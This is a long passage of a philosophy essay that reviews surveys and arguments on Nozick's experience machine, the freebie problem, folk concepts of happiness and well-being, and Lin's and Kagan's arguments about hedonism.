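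Participants again had to ignore everyone else and say what was "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". Of the 81, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

A hedonist should say that the two lives are equally good for Boris, but participants could choose only the machine or reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lack of an "equally good" option severely undermines the study.

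Cosker-Rowland had already answered this objection in a note. Only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. If respondents had thought the two lives equal, they should also have divided about evenly between the boxes, but nine in ten ticked the same one.

The first part of the reply depends on people's explanations, which may not be what caused their answers. Still, it would be odd if dozens of people thought the lives were equal and only one mentioned it. Critics who use students' explanations to discount refusals of Nozick's machine can't dismiss these explanations just because people gave them after answering.

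The second part is weaker. People who think that two options are equally good don't have to choose at random. If a restaurant offers the same meal at the same price at two tables, nearly everyone may take the table by the window. A participant who believes that the two lives are equally good for Boris might also choose on a slight preference, which could be moral or could come from a feeling that real lives are more dignified. Telling participants that Boris will be equally happy makes it *easier* for them to choose on such grounds, because on a hedonist's view the real life is no worse for Boris.

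Weijers and Nicholls call a related difficulty the "freebie problem". They observe that no reasonable person is completely certain of her own theory of well-being. If two lives are equally pleasant and one also contains something that might be good for her, she should prefer that life to be safe.

Suppose a woman is 95% sure that hedonism is true. Both of Boris's possible lives would score 60 for pleasure, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that contact with reality is worth another 20 points. She should expect 61 points from the real life and 60 from the machine. She will choose reality for Boris even though she is nearly certain that the two lives are equally good for him. If the machine offered two more points of pleasure, she would choose the machine.

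The problem also arises for other theories of well-being. Weijers and Nicholls imagine testing the theory that only the satisfaction of desires is good for a person. They compare two lives that satisfy desires equally, one full of good feeling and the other miserable. Even a firm believer in the theory should choose the happier life, since the believer loses nothing by choosing it and the good feeling might be worth something. If choices of this kind refuted hedonism, they would also refute the desire theory and any other theory that leaves out something people think might be good.

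One reply is that choosing a life for Boris is different from judging which life is better for him. The woman who is 95% sure of hedonism should choose reality, but if someone asks her which life is better, she should say that they are probably equal. Weijers and Nicholls treat the two questions as having the same effect in most cases. A survey could test whether participants treat them the same way. Lin's argument about two lives depends on the answer because it doesn't involve a choice, whereas Cosker-Rowland asked what Boris should do.

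Participants' explanations weaken the freebie problem somewhat. Someone who chose reality as a precaution would probably write "why not?" or "just in case", but most participants wrote that reality matters in itself. That explanation doesn't mention Boris, though, and "matters" is as ambiguous here as in Nozick's text. Participants were told to consider what was best for Boris himself, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that they meant "good for him".

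### When family and friends have already plugged in

In later surveys, Weijers asked about the participant's own good and left out the stranger and the divided life. He asked 140 people in the United States, also through Mechanical Turk, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a personal machine. They would have vastly more enjoyable experiences, no health problems, and contact with enhanced versions of their favourite people, none of them real. Participants had to ignore the effects on others and answer "what is the best thing for you to do for yourself in this situation?" Of the 140, 42% accepted and 58% refused.

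These participants favored the machine much more often than the students who read Nozick's case did. The question, the imagined trial run, the promise of good health, and differences between online workers and first-year students may each have contributed. Weijers thinks that 42% is bad news for philosophers who use the machine against hedonism, many of whom assumed that nearly everyone would refuse. But 58% thought that staying out was best for themselves, although hedonism implies that they should have accepted.

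Weijers then told a second group of 101 people that all their family, friends and dependants had accepted places in machines of their own. The participant would never have contact with any of them again, whether or not she plugged in, but in the machine she would seem to. Acceptance rose to 68%.

He concludes that relationships account for much of what people had seemed to value in reality. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019), a later talk, argued that people care most about continuing to experience their existing relationships. The first group's answers make this doubtful. Most of that group refused, although they could also have continued to experience those relationships, with more pleasure and better versions of the people. At least some of them must have wanted the actual people.

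The increase still has several possible explanations. Participants may have failed to ignore their families, so that the first group stayed out partly from duty and the second had no one left to stay for. They may have thought real relationships were good for themselves, in which case the second group had lost the main advantage of reality. Or the second group may have expected to be lonely. Reality would be much less pleasant if everyone you love had gone into a tank, so a hedonist can easily explain why people would want to leave it.

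This survey comes closest to removing duties to particular people, and 32% of participants still thought it best for themselves to stay out. Duty explains their answers poorly, since nobody they loved remained outside. They may have hoped to make new friends, or thought life in the tank was beneath them.

Weijers also looked for differences between people. In the first group, people who had felt depressed more often during the past week were less likely to stay out of the machine, with the odds falling by about two-fifths for each step on the scale. The odds also fell by more than a third for each step up in interest in virtual reality. In the second group, people with supportive relationships were more likely to plug in. Some of these patterns may be due to chance, because Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, and he called the exercise "fishing".

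The result for depression makes sense if people were comparing how good each life would be for themselves, because someone with less to enjoy outside the machine loses less by entering it. The result for supportive relationships also fits, since people who loved their families would miss them most. But neither result shows how much those people valued reality, and someone who is depressed might also feel less responsible for others.

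The table compares the surveys. Only the surveys in the last four rows included a question about what is best for the person concerned.

| Survey | Decision for | Pleasure in the machine compared with reality | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's 1974 case | Oneself | Whatever experiences one wants | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | Oneself | Only pleasant experiences | 29% |
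| De Brigard, real life in prison | Oneself, already inside | Much more | 87% |
| De Brigard, real life in Monaco | Oneself, already inside | Unclear, both lives pleasant | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris | A stranger, half his life inside | Much more | 54.5% |
| Weijers, personal machine | Oneself | Much more | 42% |
| Weijers, family and friends plugged in | Oneself | Much more, and reality is lonelier | 68% |
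| Cosker-Rowland, Boris | A stranger, half his life inside | The same | 10% |

The two Boris surveys are the most alike, but their results differ greatly. When Boris would be much happier in the machine, 54.5% chose it, compared with 10% when he would be equally happy. Most people therefore seem to take pleasure into account, and many will accept illusion for enough of it. People also tend to choose reality when Boris would be equally happy either way. Respondents who thought pleasure and reality were both good for him would produce this pattern. So would respondents who were almost sure of hedonism but chose reality, when happiness was equal, in case they were wrong, and those who thought only pleasure was good for him but cared slightly about reality for other reasons.

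### A survey that would separate the reasons

Weijers and Nicholls propose asking people to compare two lives that are already over. One person spent his whole life in a machine that worked perfectly, never knew it, and had very positive experiences. The other lived in reality and had slightly positive experiences. Participants rate each life from 1 to 10 on how good it was for the person living it. They can give both lives the same score, and they don't have to decide what anyone should do. Neither person is leaving an existing life or family behind.

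By their demanding standard, it is reasonable to think hedonism false unless the vast majority of acceptable answers favour the machine. If the same standard were applied to Boris, the finding that 54.5% chose the machine would count against hedonism, whereas Weijers took it to be roughly neutral. A survey that compared several groups would be more informative than one that depended on whether a single group reached a particular majority.

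The most useful comparison would keep the lives the same and change only the question. One group would rate how good each life was for the person living it. Another would say which life they would choose for themselves all things considered, or rate how admirable each life was. If people refuse the machine mainly for reasons other than their own well-being, the first group should rate life in it highly even though the second rejects it. If they think contact with reality is good for a person, the first group should also give it a lower rating.

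A researcher could then vary how much happier life in the machine is, making it as happy as real life in one version, a little happier in another, and much happier in a third. The freebie problem predicts that people who choose reality only as a precaution will switch to the machine once it offers a little more pleasure. People who are convinced that reality is good for a person should keep choosing it even when the difference is larger. But people with strong ideals should do the same, so this comparison is most useful when the researcher also varies the question.

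Two questions and three levels of pleasure make six groups. The survey would need about 270 people in each group, or about 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference like those in Weijers's steps. An online survey could recruit that many, but the debate has so far relied on much smaller groups. De Brigard had 24 people in a group, and Weijers usually had fewer than 130.

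Researchers could also check whether participants understand the question about a person's own good. Another group could read that the man in the machine had abandoned a sick child to go there and never thought about her again. His experiences would be exactly as before. If this group rates his life as worse *for him* than the first group did, either moral disapproval is affecting their ratings or they think that abandoning a child harms the parent's own life, a view an objective list theorist could accept. If the ratings do not change, hedonists would find it harder to say that participants rate the machine badly because they object to it morally.

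Participants should still explain their answers, and people who don't know what the researcher hopes to find should sort the explanations. They would need a separate category for participants who say only that reality matters. Researchers could then ask those participants whether missing out on reality made the man in the machine worse off, or whether his life was good for him and they object to it for some other reason. The survey should let participants answer that they don't know, as some probably will.

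## Whether ordinary people tell a good life from a life that is good for the person

A survey can ask what is best for Boris "for himself", but the answers are useful only if participants understand those words as philosophers do. If people don't ordinarily separate how well a man's life is going for him from how well he behaves, moral disapproval of the tank will affect their answers however carefully the researcher words the question. Buscicchi thinks most people outside philosophy do mix the two, based on experiments about the word "happy".

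### Whether a wicked person can be happy

Psychologists generally count someone as happy if she often feels good, seldom feels bad and is satisfied with her life. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas, Knobe and colleagues report five studies of whether ordinary people mean the same thing by "happy". For the first, they recruited 294 people online and 299 academics, some of them specialists in happiness.

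Participants read about a nurse, a janitor or an uncle whose state of mind met all the psychologists' conditions for happiness. In one version of the nurse's story, Sarah gives sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears. In the other, she gives them vitamins laced with pesticide, and as she falls asleep she likes to think about how many have died. Participants rated their agreement with "Sarah is happy" from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that she felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied with her life. Participants who read both versions gave the good characters an average of 6.48 and the bad ones 5.63. The specialists also rated the bad characters lower.

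Phillips and colleagues considered three explanations. People might misapply their own concept of happiness, for instance because they want to believe that the world is just. They might infer that a wicked person feels worse than the story describes. Or being good might be part of what people mean by "happy". The researchers concluded from the later studies that neither of the first two explanations accounts for the whole effect. For example, moral judgements changed people's ratings of happiness but not their ratings of similar emotions, which they should also have lowered if they thought the wicked person felt worse than described.

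An average can fall because everyone lowers their rating a little or because a few people lower it a lot. Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, reanalyzed the data and found that 67% of participants had rated the good and bad characters equally happy. The proportion was about 80% for the nurse and 60% for the janitor, but only 50% for the uncle, who reads to his niece at night in one version and rapes her in the other.

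If people withheld the word "happy" because of wickedness, the figure for the nurse, who kills children, should be lower than the figure for the janitor, who only steals from school lockers. But the janitor steals to buy alcohol, and some participants explained that an alcoholic is probably unhappy. One called the uncle "a very sick person" who can't really be happy. Kneer and Haybron conclude that people who judged the bad characters less happy were mostly imagining a troubled mind. Some may have been condemning the characters instead, since "sick" is also a term of moral abuse, but the high figure for the nurse is hard to explain without Kneer and Haybron's account.

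Kneer and Haybron then wrote stories in which a wrongdoer could more believably be cheerful, because his victims are outsiders and his society approves. Simon owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s. His slaves live in harsh conditions, but he pays little attention to them, enjoys his family and hobbies, and sleeps well. Bernard, a doctor who has cured many people, otherwise has much the same life. A second pair of stories contrasts a warrior who tortures captives with a trader who treats strangers kindly. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters equally happy. When Kneer and Haybron asked directly, about four in five also said they use "happy" only for a person's state of mind.

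These stories involve a different kind of wrong from the earlier ones, and their wrongdoers also sleep well, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. Simon, the slaveholder, takes "great pleasure" in everyday activities, while Bernard takes pleasure in many of them, which may have slightly raised Simon's ratings.

The two teams' data differ less than their conclusions. In both sets of experiments, most people ignored morality when they judged happiness, but somewhere between a fifth and a third did not. Phillips and colleagues take the effect of morality on these judgments as evidence about people's shared concept of happiness. Kneer and Haybron think a minority's judgments cannot show what that shared concept is. They add that even the bad characters in the earlier study scored well above the midpoint, so participants thought them slightly less happy than good people rather than unhappy.

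Buscicchi also describes an experiment in which the philosopher Sven Nyholm found a larger effect. Nyholm told 182 students about a doctor named Richard who works either in a Red Cross hospital or in a Nazi death camp. Richard finds his work fulfilling and sometimes enjoys it, but the suffering upsets him just as often. Students' agreement that he was happy averaged 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi. Richard's feelings are so mixed that a reader could reasonably call him happy or not, so moral opinion can have more influence on the answer. Life in Nozick's machine is plainly pleasant, so in this respect it resembles Simon's life more than Richard's.

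All these experiments are about happiness, but Buscicchi draws a conclusion about well-being from them, and that step needs its own evidence. Someone might use "happy" partly as praise and still think a happy person's life can go badly for them, or use the word only for feelings and think well-being takes more than feeling good.

### "Doing well" and leading a good life

Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The folk concept of the good life*, asked about well-being more directly. They gave 283 Americans the stories about the plantation and the warrior, or a new one about a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. Each participant read about a good and a bad character on one screen and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each was morally good, happy, doing well and leading a good life.

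The gap between the good and bad characters was 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary) for "happy", 0.43 for "doing well" and 1.02 for "leads a good life". By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. About three-quarters of participants rated the bad characters, such as the slaveholder, as happy as the good ones and as doing as well, but only about a third thought they led equally good lives.

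Wrongdoing therefore lowers people's ratings of whether someone has a good life much more than their ratings of that person's well-being. The average rating for "doing well" still fell, because roughly a quarter of participants lowered theirs. They may believe, as Plato and Aristotle did, that vice is bad for the vicious.

*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* suggests that people use "good life" for an overall verdict on everything that matters in a life, including both morality and well-being. The phrase does not simply mean "morally good life", since the bad characters scored near the bottom for morality but around the middle for having a good life, presumably because participants gave them some credit for their pleasant days. A hedonist suspects that people who reject the machine are making a similar overall judgement.

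Kneer and Haybron acknowledge that they assume "doing well" expresses the concept of well-being. In everyday speech the phrase can also mean being prosperous or healthy, and Simon and Bernard are both wealthy. A participant who took it to mean being prosperous would naturally give them the same score, whatever she thought about morality and self-interest. Kneer and Haybron also allow that their results may hold only for American English speakers.

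### The man whose family despises him

None of the good and bad characters is mistaken about his life in the way a person in the tank is. Kneer and Haybron had tested that kind of mistake in earlier experiments, which Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues summarise in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*. In the main story, much as in Nozick's 1989 case, a man is cheerful and satisfied with his life only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after they learned of the deception. Some rated how happy he was, and others rated how well he was doing, how good or enviable his life was, or how much well-being he had.

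For every term, the man's state of mind affected the ratings far more than the facts he didn't know. But the hidden facts lowered ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" more than ratings of "happy". In two further experiments, Kneer and Haybron paired good and bad outward circumstances with good and bad states of mind. Circumstances had a sizeable effect on judgements of well-being, but a much smaller one than state of mind.

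Haybron had found a sharper contrast some years earlier in an informal survey. According to *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), a philosophy blog post, he described a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is all going catastrophically badly. Participants said the man was happy but lacked well-being. Haybron called his methods primitive in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, so the later experiments deserve more weight. The two results are compatible if people think that unknown misfortunes make someone somewhat worse off and that a great many of them outweigh a good mood.

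The deceived man is a more useful case for the critic of hedonism than the slaveholder. He has done nothing wrong, so participants who lower their ratings of how well he is doing can't be expressing disapproval of him. They may still be reacting to his family's cruelty, as people may react to whoever plugs a sleeping man into the machine. The man's feelings affected the ratings much more than the deception did, which gives the hedonist some support and fits the results of the Boris surveys.

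### How well a life goes "for him"

Bronsteen and colleagues used a question much closer to the philosophers' wording. They doubted that people would understand "well-being" or "welfare", so they asked, "How well did Richard's life go for him?" Each of the 1,253 participants read one version of a story in which Richard was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The researchers varied either how happy he was, how much he achieved or whether he had wanted that career, and kept the other two the same. The table shows the average ratings, again from 1 to 7.

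| What varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard's happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| His achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Whether he had wanted the career | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Happiness made the most difference, but achievement added about 1.3 points even though the story states repeatedly that the obscure Richard is very happy and doesn't care about recognition. Getting the career he had always wanted added about one point.

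In a second study, 1,128 people read about someone whose life was good in one way and bad in another. Jenny, for instance, either enjoys teaching ballet in a small town but wishes she were a famous dancer in Paris, or is a famous dancer in Paris, as she always wanted, but is miserable. Ratings averaged 5.57 for happy people who lacked what they wanted and 3.71 for miserable people who had it. The gap between happy people without success and successful people without happiness was smaller, 5.02 against 3.89.

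Participants may have taken "for him" to ask how Richard felt, just as "How was the party for you?" asks whether you enjoyed it. Happiness would then have mattered most to their ratings, whatever they thought about well-being. This reading does not easily explain why his achievement also made a difference, since the stories describe him as very happy throughout. But participants who took "for him" to mean "in his opinion" might have assumed, despite what the story states, that a famous painter is more pleased with his life than an obscure one, so the wording could still explain some of the effect of achievement.

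Philosophers divide differently from ordinary people. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 53% supported an objective list theory of well-being, 19% desire theory and 13% hedonism, and 77% said they would not enter Nozick's machine. These results are only loosely comparable with those for ordinary people, whom Bronsteen and colleagues asked about cases rather than theories. A philosopher could agree that Jenny is better off as a happy teacher and still think that knowledge and friendship are good for her whether or not she enjoys them.

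The stories about Richard and Jenny leave out morality and deception. Richard knows whether he is famous, and Jenny knows where she lives. Bronsteen and colleagues therefore tested the best wording without a wrongdoer or a deceived man. Kneer and Haybron asked about wrongdoers and a deceived man, but used other wordings. In the missing experiment, people would hear about Simon and Bernard and say how well each man's life went for him.

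### Wording a question about the machine

A researcher who wants to know whether the man in the tank is worse off should not ask whether he has a good life, because two people in three appear to include morality in their answer. Asking whether he is happy is too narrow, because most people use "happy" to describe a state of mind, which the machine is stipulated to provide. Even someone who firmly believes in the value of reality could answer yes.

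The best wording these researchers tried is probably "How well did his life go for him?", asked about a life that has ended. "Doing well" is more awkward when the person is floating in a tank and doing very little. Weijers's question about Boris includes the important words "for himself", but people answer it with a choice, not a rating.

The researcher should also ask separately how happy the man was and how admirable his life was. Kneer and Haybron mention the possibility that people lower a rating because they have no other way to express disapproval. Their own participants could condemn Simon in one answer and judge how he was doing in another. A participant who can say that the tank is contemptible has less need to show it by lowering her rating of the man's well-being. If she calls him very happy and still rates his life as going badly for him, she has drawn the distinction that hedonists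 say people miss.

The experiments also suggest a better way to test for the influence of moral disapproval than a story about a man who abandons a sick child to enter the machine. Readers may refuse to believe that such a father feels no guilt, as they refused to believe that the uncle was content. The story could instead describe a man who paid for his place in the tank with profits from a mine on another continent and never thought about its workers. If people rate his life in the tank as highly as that of a man who earned the money honestly, moral disapproval is not affecting their answers to this question much.

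If the findings about Simon carry over, moral disapproval should have only a modest influence on judgements about the tank. Three people in four thought a slaveholder was doing as well as a kindly doctor, so it would be surprising if the milder fault of self-indulgence led most people to call a blissful man badly off. Nearly half of Weijers's participants chose reality for Boris even though it meant much less pleasure, compared with the quarter who marked Simon down. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because people judging Simon could give both men the same score, while those judging Boris had to pick one life.

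Besides morality, the hedonist can appeal to the thought that a life is unworthy of a human being, as the carpenter thinks life in the tank is. The stories of Simon, the warrior and the businessman don't test this explanation, because all three lead active lives among other people and nobody would think their lives unworthy in that way. The nearest evidence concerns intelligence. Bronsteen and colleagues report that Yang, Knobe and Dunham (2021) found that people's judgements of someone's happiness varied with how good he was but not with how intelligent he was. If people don't count a lack of intelligence against a person's happiness, perhaps they wouldn't count a lack of real work against his well-being unless they thought that real work was good for him. But this inference goes well beyond the evidence, since the result is about the word "happy" and the stories in these experiments contain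 no machine.

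## Comparing two lives that feel the same from the inside

The surveys about Boris asked people to pick a life for him, and people may pick for reasons unrelated to how well the life would go. Instead of asking for a choice, a critic of hedonism can describe two lives that are already over, stipulate that they felt exactly the same from the inside, and ask whether one went better than the other for the person who lived it.

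### Molly and Polly

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) compares two women, P and Q. P writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, is brave, kind and witty, decides for herself how to live, and enjoys all of it. Q spends her whole life from birth on an experience machine, where neuropsychologists replay a copy of P's experiences that she could not tell from the originals by introspection. Hedonism implies that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp, though a hedonist himself, expects most people to recoil from that conclusion.

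In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) retells the case with twins. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Polly goes into the machine a few minutes after her birth, has experiences that match Molly's moment for moment, and dies content at the same age, never knowing that her life was unreal.

Hawkins prefers this version because refusals are hard to interpret. She herself would refuse to plug in, because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she would want to know even if knowing weren't good for her. Nobody makes a decision in the twins' case, so this problem doesn't arise. Readers also have less reason to worry that the machine will break down, because Polly's life is over and the machine never broke down.

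### Lin's argument

Crisp raised the comparison as a difficulty for his own view. Lin built an argument against hedonism on it, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Lives A and B are experientially identical, but A takes place in the real world and B in an experience machine.
2. If hedonism is true, A and B are equally good for the people who live them.
3. A seems better than B for the person who lives it.
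4. So there is some reason to think that hedonism is false.

The second premise follows from what hedonists usually believe. If two lives feel the same, they contain the same pleasures and pains, and hedonists count nothing else. Feldman's version of hedonism would let a hedonist reject the premise, because most of the pleasures in B are taken in things that never happened, but Lin thinks a variant of his own argument works against that version too.

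The third premise is directly about well-being. Lin makes no claim about whether people would plug in, or about what they desire or value, so he doesn't need the step that Kawall and Silverstein attacked. Status quo bias shouldn't matter either, because neither person moves from one kind of life to another.

Making the experiences equal also removes a complication from Nozick's case. Geist (2024) points out in a student essay, *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, that a person who rejects hedonism may still plug in for the extra pleasure. Life B offers no extra pleasure, so anyone who places any value on contact with reality should prefer life A.

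For the same reason, the comparison can't show *how much* anything besides pleasure is worth. When Crisp wrote about the machine on a blog, one reader asked what knowledge could be good enough to outweigh a severe migraine, and couldn't think of any. Lin's argument is compatible with there being no such knowledge. Hedonism would still be false, but life in a tank that was slightly more pleasant than the real world might be better than life outside it.

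### Why Lin claims only some support

Some philosophers think the machine refutes hedonism, and others think it doesn't count against hedonism at all. Lin takes a position between the two. He thinks A seeming better is some evidence that it is better, but that other evidence could outweigh it.

A good explanation of why A seems better might also weaken the evidence. Silverstein and Crisp both offer one, though Lin notes that only Silverstein claims such an explanation could leave the judgement with no force at all. The freebie problem also arises if people who are asked which life was better respond as cautiously as people who have to choose one. Even Geist, who thinks this problem ruins the comparison, accepts that experience machines may give a weak reason to reject theories on which only experiences matter.

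Crisp offers the hedonist some evidence of the same kind. He imagines a third woman, R, who writes the novel and makes the discoveries but takes no pleasure in any of it, and doesn't suffer either. He doubts that her life has any value *for her*. If he is right, perhaps writing a novel or making a discovery doesn't in itself benefit a person.

But R's case also fits the idea that such things benefit people only when people enjoy them. Some philosophers think well-being consists in enjoying things that are really valuable. On that view, R gains nothing from her novel because she doesn't enjoy it, and Q gains nothing from her enjoyment because she never wrote the novel she enjoys. Awkwardly, this makes Q no better off than R, despite Q's lifetime of bliss. A critic would do better to say that pleasure is good for a person whatever its source, but better when it comes from a real novel.

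### Whether the argument begs the question

A hedonist may object that the third premise begs the question, since nobody convinced of hedonism would agree that A is better than B. Lin answers that in any valid argument, the premises cannot all be true unless the conclusion is, and a reason to doubt the conclusion is a reason to doubt that the premises are all true. If either fact made an argument question-begging, every valid argument would beg the question.

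He uses a more demanding test from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, which is roughly whether people could have a reason to believe the premise before they had any reason to believe the conclusion. The best evidence that they could comes from hedonists. Without first rejecting hedonism, Crisp came to expect most people to recoil from the claim that P and Q are equally well off, and Bramble came to have a strong intuition that plugging in would not be best for a person.

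The argument may still not persuade someone to whom the two lives seem equal. Lin cites James Pryor, who argues that an argument can support its conclusion even if it will never persuade some audiences. That seems right, but it means the strength of Lin's argument depends on how many careful people share the judgement that the lives are unequal, and on whether their judgement is about well-being.

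### Reading two biographies

Hawkins says that once nobody has to choose, desires unrelated to welfare cannot distract us. This is true of desires, but people also judge lives they have no wish to lead. Someone comparing Molly's life with Polly's is like a reader of two biographies, and such readers often ask whether a life makes a good story or does credit to the person who led it. The carpenter who thinks that people are made for work and company will find Polly's life unworthy of a human being even if nobody offers it to him.

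Comparing two lives, instead of choosing whether to enter the machine, removes the influence of duties to one's family, disapproval of self-indulgence and fear of the machine. Perfectionist and aesthetic concerns remain, and the comparison may even make them more prominent.

Hawkins's version also raises a new moral concern, because the neuropsychologists take the newborn Polly from her parents and put her in a tank. Readers may be so appalled by this that they rate her life lower, just as their reaction to whoever plugs in a sleeping man may affect how they judge his life.

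People usually pity someone because something bad has happened to her, so a reader who pities Polly probably thinks that Polly has lost out. A reader who feels only distaste at the thought of a body in a tank may be judging something other than Polly's own good. Feelings are a rough guide, and a hedonist could agree with Silverstein that people pity Polly out of habit. But Griffin and Bramble have both thought about the distinction and still say that they are judging a person's own good, so the hedonist can't simply assume that other people confuse that with something else.

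### What a life gives to other people

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonistic utilitarianism, suggest that the real life seems better for a moral reason, because it contributes something to the world. This explanation fits Crisp's example well. P's novel has readers, her discoveries presumably help people, and her friends enjoy her kindness and wit, while Q does nothing for anybody. Someone who ranks P above Q may be giving P credit for what other people got out of her life.

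Lin's version deals with only part of this. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe it, nobody cares about the person in the machine or depends on him. This stops readers from worrying about people he has left behind, but the person in the real world may still do a great deal of good, and readers may count that good when they compare the two lives.

We can remove this influence by comparing two lives that affect nobody else. Suppose that two sisters are lost at sea at thirty, and nobody hears from either of them again. One washes up on an uninhabited island, where she lives alone for forty years. She builds a boat, works out the tides and climbs the mountain in the middle. The friendly beings from another galaxy pick up the other sister, who is so badly injured that they can keep her alive only in a tank. They give her the same experiences, moment by moment, as the sister on the island. After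 the sisters die, a volcano destroys everything on the island.

Neither sister has chosen anything, wronged anyone or been wronged, and neither has contributed anything to the world in those forty years. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer's explanation is complete, the two lives should now seem equally good. None of the surveys included a pair like this, but many readers will probably still think the sister on the island had the life that was better for her. She really did build a boat, and nearly everything her sister believes about those forty years is false.

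The difference will probably seem smaller than the one between Molly and Polly. This could mean that some of Molly's advantage came from the good she did. But removing every effect on other people also removes friends. Many critics of hedonism think friends are good for a person, so they would also expect the difference to shrink.

One could instead keep the friends and balance the effects on other people. Suppose a woman called Dora takes the place in the world that Polly would have had, and makes Polly's would-be friends exactly as happy as Polly would have. Nobody else is then worse off because Polly is in the tank, but Polly still has no friends. If her life still seems to have gone worse than it would have outside, the reason can't be that other people lost something. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that people value contributions without checking whether someone else would have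 made them. We admire a surgeon who saves a life even if a colleague was on call. This is a fair reply about Polly and Dora, but not about the island, where there is no contribution to admire.

We can also test the explanation on the nurse who poisons children. If she spent her life in a tank, poisoning children who don't exist and enjoying it just as much, she would do far less harm, and the world would clearly be better. It is much less clear that she would be better off, though someone who thinks vice is bad for the vicious might say so. People who can distinguish what is better for the world from what is better for the nurse can probably make the same distinction in Molly's case.

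### The deceived businessman

The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives a well-known example similar to Nozick's case of a man whose friends and family deceive him. A businessman dies believing that he had everything he wanted, including a loving wife, adoring children, a successful company and the respect of his community. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had been stealing from the company, which will soon be bankrupt. A second businessman dies with the same beliefs, but his are true.

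Weijers and Nicholls consider Lin's argument "verging on redundant" because the two men's experiences are the same. But both cases are useful, since each is open to a different suspicion. A reader may judge the deceived businessman's life worse because the people around him are contemptible, but the sister in the tank has no such people around her. Her life may instead seem unworthy of a human being because she spends it in a tank, whereas the businessman goes to the office, raises children and gives money away like anyone else. If both lives seem worse for the person than their real counterparts, neither disgust at the deceivers nor the indignity of the tank can explain both judgements.

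Kagan's *Me and My Life* (1994) uses the businessman to distinguish how well off a person is from how well that person's life goes. A man's life includes his marriage and career, which depend on what other people do behind his back. On Kagan's view, the man himself is only a mind and a body. Hawkins's *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?* (2015) sets out Kagan's argument about the person step by step.

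1. If a person's well-being goes up, the person has benefited.
2. To benefit, a person has to change in himself, and not only in his relations to other things.
3. A person is no more than a mind and a body.
4. So a person's well-being can go up only through a change in his mind or body.

The same reasoning applies to harm. When the wife takes a lover and her husband never suspects it, nothing in his mind or body is different, so he himself is no worse off. But his life is worse, because his marriage is now a sham.

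This would save hedonism about the person from Lin's argument. The hedonist could agree that Molly had a better life than Polly but deny that Molly was better off. The hedonist would not have to tell readers that they have been thinking about morality or that evolution has misled them. Their judgement would be correct, but it would be about how good a life is, which hedonism about the person doesn't describe.

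But it would not show that hedonism is true. The conclusion allows anything in the mind to matter to well-being, including patience or intelligence, and Kagan is sympathetic to counting the body as well. Polly's body has spent a century in a tank, so if bodily condition counts in itself, even the twins might not be equally well off.

### Whether a benefit has to change the person

Hawkins thinks that the second step of the argument seems plausible largely because of the examples that come to mind. If a woman very much wants something to happen and you bring it about, but she will never find out, it sounds odd to say that you have benefited her. But a woman who knows what is happening in her own life has a relation to the world that a deceived woman lacks, and it is less clear that this relation doesn't benefit her. Hawkins says only that judgements in this area are too murky for Kagan's argument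 to be decisive.

The blog post *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) suggests a different reply. If people subtly mock you and you don't realise it, the experience feels like any pleasant conversation. Yet you and the people who care about you have reason to hope that this doesn't happen to you, and the hope is plausibly for your sake. The example is helpful because it is so small. One could easily think that a false marriage spoils the shape of a man's life, whether or not it is bad for the man himself, but one afternoon of hidden mockery hardly changes the shape of a life. So if it is bad at all, it seems to be bad for the person being mocked.

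Kagan's defender can say that a friend who hopes this is still hoping that your life goes well, and does so because he cares about you. That may be true, but then others can want a person's life to go well for his sake, which is close to what most people mean by its being good for him. Sumner's definition of welfare doesn't separate a life's going well from its being good for the person either, because it mentions both the life and the person living it.

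A hedonist might still distinguish between how well off a person is and how well his life goes. But her theory would then cover only how well off people are in a narrow sense, and she would have to accept that a person can sensibly care more about how his life goes. If someone told the businessman the facts on his deathbed, he would probably take little comfort in learning that he had been well off even though his life had gone badly.

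### What the deceived person is missing

Suppose the businessman and Polly really are worse off than their counterparts. Hawkins points out that this could be because of what happened or because of what they didn't know. The affair itself might be bad for the businessman, whether or not he knows about it. Or it might be good for a person to know the important facts about his own life, and the businessman doesn't know them.

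Her example resembles Parfit's parent in exile. A mother wants the way she raised her children to have helped them flourish, but she may never learn how they are doing. The table shows how each outcome would affect her own good on three views. To keep the views distinct, it assumes that she has no separate desire to know how her children are doing.

| What happens | The fulfilled desire counts | Only knowledge counts | Events count, but only if known |
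|---|---|---|---|
| She helped them, and knows it | Good | Good | Good |
| She helped them, and never finds out | Good | No effect | No effect |
| She did not help them, and knows it | Bad | Good | Bad |
| She did not help them, and never finds out | Bad | No effect | No effect |

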